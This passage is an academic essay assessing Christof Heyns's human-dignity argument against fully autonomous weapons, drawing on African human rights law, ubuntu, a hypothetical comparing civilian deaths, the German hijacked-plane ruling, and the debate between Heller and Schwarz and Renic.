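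Haiden allows that a death by machine could be undignified even if the victim neither feared it nor knew about it. We can wrong the dead by desecrating their bodies, and a person who cheats on a partner wrongs the partner even if the partner never finds out. In both cases, however, we can say what the wrongful act is. With machine killing, the only candidate is letting a machine decide, and the claim that machine killing treats people as objects was supposed to show that this is wrong. The idea of a worse death therefore adds little to that claim apart from the victim's dread.

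### The users lose their moral agency

Heyns thought autonomous weapons may also harm the dignity of the people on whose behalf they kill. He took dignity to include being a moral agent, someone who makes moral choices and is responsible for the outcome. A machine that replaces the human decision may take this away. He wanted every death in war, including a lawful one, to rest on somebody's conscience, partly because societies learn from that burden. Veterans teach their children and grandchildren about the harm war does. Heyns feared that if machines do the killing, people will have less reason to work to prevent wars.

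Saxon argues that a lawful killing by machine does not violate the dignity of the person who dies, because soldiers have always killed enemies without owing them a reason. In Saxon's view, it violates only the dignity of the living, who hand over complex decisions about values to machines. People develop judgement by reflecting on experience, and autonomous warfare will move too fast for them to reflect or step in. Saxon therefore rejects Heyns's claim about the target but reaches a similar conclusion about the users.

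Renic and Schwarz describe how the loss might happen, using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on mass violence. People kill more readily when an authority approves, when killing becomes routine, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. A computer can serve as the authority, since operators tend to defer to it. Dividing the killing into technical tasks makes it routine. But some of their evidence comes from the American drone programme, which used human pilots. Barack Obama said its machinery "started becoming too easy". Heyns did not want to ban armed drones, so he would have to show that autonomy makes this effect much worse.

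Renic and Schwarz report that some defenders of autonomous weapons think machines could relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and spare them lasting moral injury, but Heyns wanted a person to carry that burden.

Haiden objects that the people who launch the weapon still make a moral decision, as distant generals and politicians do today. They do, but someone who launches a weapon for a month over a whole province has decided very little about any particular death. A harder question for Heyns is who wrongs the users. A commander who chooses the weapon gives up his own judgement, and it is odd to call that a violation of his rights. Citizens may not have chosen the weapon, but they don't take part in soldiers' targeting decisions either. The loss may be serious without violating anyone's dignity in the sense that Zając's test requires. It looks more like a reason why people have a duty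 to keep making these decisions themselves.

### Is the objection really about consciousness?

Haiden thinks that Heyns misdescribed his own objection. A machine could reason in complex ways about how to preserve human life, take great risks to do so, and kill only rarely, to protect other people. Such a machine would not be unthinking, and it might give human life more consideration than an exhausted soldier would. If Heyns would still object to it, Haiden argues, the machine must lack something other than thought. He suggests that it lacks consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be this machine, whereas there is something it is like to be a person. The machine cannot feel the weight of a decision or grasp that its target has a point of view.

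This reading avoids a suspicion Pop raises, that the argument simply assumes our species is superior. But it probably isn't quite what Heyns meant. He complained that machines lack mortality as well as morality, and he called justice "a strictly human affair". On Haiden's reading, a conscious machine might be allowed to kill, and nothing Heyns wrote suggests he would have agreed.

Haiden then asks why a killer without consciousness should violate anyone's dignity. He thinks the most promising answer is that sending such a machine expresses disrespect. Suppose a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The critic works conscientiously, yet the paper seems to have slighted the pianist. But the pianist may be glad to have her, because many people read her reviews. The meaning of the choice depends on how people interpret it, so Haiden concludes that killing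 by machine does not necessarily violate dignity. He allows that it might sometimes do so, and thinks we first have to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings.

Heyns also thought that most people would probably recoil from these weapons. He wrote that the strength of such reactions "cannot be ignored", because law protects deeply held human concerns as well as following logic. A 2015 report by the UN's disarmament research institute, which Haiden quotes, suggested that "instinctual revulsion" at the idea might be a response to a violation of dignity.

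Widespread revulsion at a weapon might be evidence that it violates dignity, but people have also felt revulsion at things that wronged nobody. A survey could establish how many people find a weapon unacceptable, which would matter to a government deciding whether to ban it, but it could not show whether the weapon violates dignity. If Haiden is right that the insult depends on how people understand the act, widespread revulsion would count for more, though it could fade as people grew used to the machines.

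## The right to a dignified life, and the case where machines would save lives

Heyns subtitled his 2017 article "an African perspective". The main idea he took from African human rights law was that the right to life protects a dignified life as well as survival. He relied on this idea most in the hardest case for his argument, where a ban on fully autonomous weapons would lead to more deaths.

### What the African sources provide

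Article 5 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, gives every individual a right to respect for "the dignity inherent in a human being". (Heyns's footnote instead cites Article 7, which concerns fair trials.) Heyns contrasted the Charter with the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not recognise dignity as a right, and with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which mentions dignity only in passing. An African lawyer can therefore argue directly from a treaty right to dignity.

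The African Commission monitors how states apply the Charter. In its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), it wrote that the Charter protects a dignified life, not only life "in a narrow sense". It concluded that states must protect the environment, respond to famines and epidemics, and run health systems that keep women from dying in childbirth. It also wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets in war "should be subject to meaningful human control".

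The Commission's text is weaker support for Heyns than it seems, because he helped to draft it. The Commission thanks him by name in the preface, and *Christof as Pan-African humanitarian lawyer*, a tribute by Mabeza, a Red Cross legal adviser, calls him a resource person for the drafting. The Commission gave the text official standing by adopting it, but offered no argument for the sentence on human control that Heyns could use against a critic.

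The Commission also used "dignified life" differently from Heyns. In the General Comment, the phrase always adds to states' duties, requiring them to secure the conditions for a decent life as well as keep people alive. Heyns used it to limit what a state may do to keep people alive. The Commission did not take that step, though it did not rule it out. It even wrote that armies should consider new weapons technologies only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life. A weapon that spares civilians might meet that condition without meeting the requirement of human control.

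The idea also has sources outside Africa. Amnesty International, commenting on the draft in 2015, pointed out that another regional human rights body had already required states to guarantee access to the conditions for a dignified life. Heyns cited an Indian case and took the contrasting term "bare life" from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben.

### Ubuntu and the view from poorer states

Heyns mentions ubuntu once, in a footnote, as the concept from the Nguni languages of southern Africa that "I am because we are". His source is the international lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who traces ubuntu to pre-colonial Zimbabwe in *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016) and treats it as the equivalent of "humanity". On this view, nobody is human alone, because people give one another their humanity and have to sustain it in one another. Some scholars want to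 keep "humanity" out of the debate because they find it too vague. Chengeta answers by defining it through human dignity, and concludes that ubuntu rules out leaving life-and-death decisions to robots.

Heyns never quite explained why it matters who decides to fire if the missile is the same, and ubuntu could have helped him. If humanity exists between people, as ubuntu holds, a soldier and his enemy can still recognise each other, and a machine cannot take part in that. But a soldier who fires hardly honours the relationship either. Ubuntu also ties each person's life to the lives of others, which is a reason to save as many lives as possible. *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Pretoria, starts from similar communal premises and finds clear cases where AI would undermine dignity and others where it would clearly enhance it.

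A communal approach may also change who has to answer for a death. Heyns wanted each killing to rest on somebody's conscience, whereas *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a *Regulation & Governance* article that draws on ubuntu, puts collective human accountability at the centre.

Heyns's other concern about Africa was political. He thought that a battle between robots and mortal humans raises a special problem of dignity, which is worse if rich countries use the robots against poor ones. Armed drones already create much the same imbalance. Just Security, an American law website, raised the question of how people concerned about American drone campaigns flown from African bases would receive the General Comment. African armies also face risks from their own weapons. Chengeta recalls a 2007 training exercise in South Africa in which a robotic cannon began firing on its own and killed nine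 soldiers.

In the *Midlands State University Law Review* (2026), Chengeta and Gift Manyatera argue that the law of war may be flawed from the start as a standard for judging autonomous weapons, because colonial powers shaped it without the people they ruled. Twelve European countries negotiated the Geneva Convention of 1864, and few African nations took part in the Geneva conference of 1949. Yet powerful states insist on judging autonomous weapons by the law of war alone, and at a UN meeting in December 2021 several states objected to including human rights law in the report. Chengeta and Manyatera ask whether a weapon could be unlawful because it makes it easier for one state to invade another, or for one people to dominate another. They also report that the African Group of states told the UN in 2018 that autonomous weapons are inconsistent with ubuntu.

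This is more radical than anything Heyns argued, since he accepted the law of war as the test of whether a wartime killing is arbitrary. Mabeza remembers him fighting the idea that international law belongs to the West. If Chengeta and Manyatera are right, a weapon could comply fully with the law of war and still be unacceptable for a reason unrelated to who decides to kill. But that reason would apply equally to bombers and cruise missiles.

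Most of Heyns's moral reasoning comes from outside Africa. He took the principle that everyone is owed "equal concern and respect" from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and interpreted it as taking people seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals. He cited Hannah Arendt for the demand that particular questions receive particular answers, and Thomas Nagel for the claim that force in war must remain a relationship between persons. Dworkin's focus on separate individuals fits poorly with the communal values that the Commission invoked. The African sources give the argument a firmer legal basis and a political setting, but someone who had never heard of ubuntu could accept nearly every step. Chengeta would probably accept this, since he writes that the humanist approach is not exclusive to Africa.

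### Ten deaths or six

Heyns accepted that if fully autonomous weapons became better than humans at proper targeting, banning them could lead to a great many deaths. He asked whether defenders of human rights should really give up such weapons for "vague considerations such as dignity".

In a hypothetical case, an army attacks a town where 1,000 civilians live. If soldiers choose the targets, 10 civilians will die, and if fully autonomous weapons choose them, 6 will. The army wins and kills the same number of enemy soldiers either way. A ban on these weapons would therefore lead to four more civilian deaths.

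A supporter of the weapons might argue that the right to life is the supreme right, so saving four lives must outweigh anyone's dignity. Heyns replied that this makes little sense if the right to life protects a dignified life, because dignity is then part of the supreme right and life cannot simply outrank it.

That reply defeats one argument for the weapons but is not itself an argument against them. The four civilians would also lose their dignified lives by dying. We still have to compare their deaths with the indignity of being killed by a machine, which the enemy soldiers and the other six civilians would suffer. Each civilian in the town has a 1% chance of dying under human targeting and a 0.6% chance under machine targeting. A resident would prefer the soldiers for her own sake only if she considered death by machine more than two-thirds worse than death at human hands, or believed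 that living under such machines would badly damage her life in the meantime. Heyns believed something like this, but many residents would probably choose the machines.

Heyns was also unclear about how firm the ban should be. He wrote that the choice requires a judgement about "all the costs and benefits", including our notions of a dignified life. If so, saving enough lives could justify the weapons. But he then compared the weapons to torture, which human rights law forbids however many lives it might save.

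### Torture, surveillance and landmines

Heyns used torture to show that human rights do not always favour the safest option. The comparison does show this, but torture inflicts terrible suffering on someone who would otherwise be spared it. In the town, the enemy soldiers die whether or not the army uses the machines. Using the machines only removes the human decision about their deaths, and someone must already believe that this matters enormously for the comparison with torture to seem apt.

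Mass surveillance is a closer parallel. It might expose terrorist plots, yet Heyns thought that beyond some point the value we place on privacy rules it out. Its harm is less tangible and falls on a whole society, as he believed the harm of autonomous weapons would. But limits on surveillance usually depend on how much of it there is and what it achieves. By analogy, a state might allow fully autonomous weapons only where they save many lives, which is less than the ban Heyns wanted.

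He also denied that the choice is between civilians' lives and their enemies' dignity. He argued that machines will still make errors that kill civilians, perhaps with nobody to answer for them, that they kill lawful targets arbitrarily, and that they may violate the dignity of both the targets and the people in whose name they kill. In the town, the machines make fewer fatal errors than the soldiers do, so errors alone count in the machines' favour. His other objections all arise from the absence of a human decision, and listing that absence under several rights will not persuade anyone who doubts that it is so serious.

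A different reply compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which Heyns supported banning because of the risk of abuse. Autonomous weapons might carry a similar risk, even if they perform well in the town. This is a good reason for a treaty, and it does not depend on dignity. But the reply does not address the hardest case, because it assumes the weapons would do more harm than good once armies everywhere had them.

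There is some reason to think they might. Even Heller, a leading critic of the case against autonomous weapons, thinks the most persuasive objection to them is a version of Heyns's fear that wars would become harder to prevent. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he accepts that democracies may go to war more easily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers or kill fewer civilians. But he replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. In the invented example, the weapons would save no lives if they led armies to make two-thirds more attacks of this kind, because 6 deaths would become 10.

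Heyns could have given another answer, though he did not develop it. Since he did not object to autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, the fair comparison may be between full autonomy and the same technology with a person in charge. If the controlled weapon would kill 7 civilians in the town, a ban on full autonomy would lead to one more death rather than four. The size of the difference will vary. Heller points out that people sometimes distrust a machine's recommendations even when they have no reason to, so a human supervisor could make an accurate weapon worse.

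### The German ruling on hijacked planes

Heyns's best legal example of dignity prevailing over the number of lives saved comes from Germany. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2003 incident when a man threatened to crash a hijacked aircraft into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt, parliament passed an aviation law. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers meant to kill people with it and nothing else would stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

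The court held that the state would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects by killing them to save others. It did not matter that they might be about to die anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. Heyns added his own objection that the legislature had decided on deaths in advance.

But the Federal Constitutional Court held that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them responsible for what they had freely chosen to do, which treats them as subjects. They could also save themselves at any moment by abandoning their plan. The court struck down this part of the law too, but only because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. The judges therefore had no objection based on dignity to a law that authorised such killings before any particular hijacking took place.

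Enemy soldiers are more like the attackers than like the passengers. The resemblance is imperfect, because a conscript asleep in his barracks may not have chosen to fight and cannot end the danger by turning back. Still, the ruling does little to support Heyns's argument about lawful targets, the people he most needs to protect.

The hijacking ruling helps Heyns even less on the question of who decides. A human minister would have considered each hijacking, and the court still found that killing the passengers would violate their dignity, because it would use the killing of innocent people as a means of saving others. Civilian bystanders in war are more like the passengers, but if the ruling applied to them, their deaths would violate dignity under human targeting too. The court limited the ruling to operations outside a state of war. In the invented town, more innocent people die with the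 ban than without it.

### Heller's objection and the reply

In his 2016 chapter, Heyns wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than humans. Heller quotes this passage and replies that the machine makes no decision, because it carries out targeting rules that people have given it, so whenever it kills, a human has decided to kill.

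Heller's larger objection is to the kind of argument Heyns was making, a deontological one, which holds regardless of the results. Schwarz and Renic quote his complaint that such objections would prohibit autonomous weapons even if they led to fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants. Heller judges weapons by their consequences, and in his 2025 essay he calls it "ethically problematic" to reject them in those circumstances. In the town example, he would ask what justifies four more civilian deaths.

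Heller compares machines with soldiers one combat situation at a time, without assuming that machines are already better, and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use them. He thinks machines may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in cities this may take decades or never happen. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines cannot do better. He is optimistic partly because psychological research shows that fear, stress and bias distort people's decisions, and because armies can do little to train these out of soldiers.

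Schwarz and Renic had already argued in *Crimes of Dispassion* that a targeting process can itself wrong people, and they dispute both parts of Heller's case. They argue that writing the program is not the same as deciding to kill, because nobody can know exactly what the weapon will do. Heller compares writing the program to firing into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that soldiers who do this still understand what it means to kill a person.

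They also doubt that anyone can weigh the harms and benefits as easily as Heller supposes. Some of his evidence for machine accuracy came from companies selling the technology. One figure, a "nearly 95% certainty" in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if the system were that accurate in war, most of the people it flagged could be unarmed. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed. It will correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 who are unarmed. Heller could fairly ask how many mistakes soldiers would make in the same crowd.

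Schwarz and Renic prefer to judge these systems by how armies use them. They cite Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to find targets, where a person may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. They expect speed and volume to make war more violent. Their objection is a serious challenge to Heller's forecast, but it concerns outcomes, as his forecast does, so better systems and better evidence could answer it. If the numbers are correct, the objection gives no reason to prefer 10 deaths to 6.

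That requires their view that machines are "intrinsically evil as instruments of killing" because they stand outside human relations and human law. Heller objects that they never explain why a machine with no idea of the value of life would make war more violent. He misses part of their point, since a person can believe that a killing wrongs its victim without believing that it leads to more killing. But the four civilians in the town have a claim too, and neither Heyns nor Schwarz and Renic show why the wrong done by a machine's decision should outweigh it.
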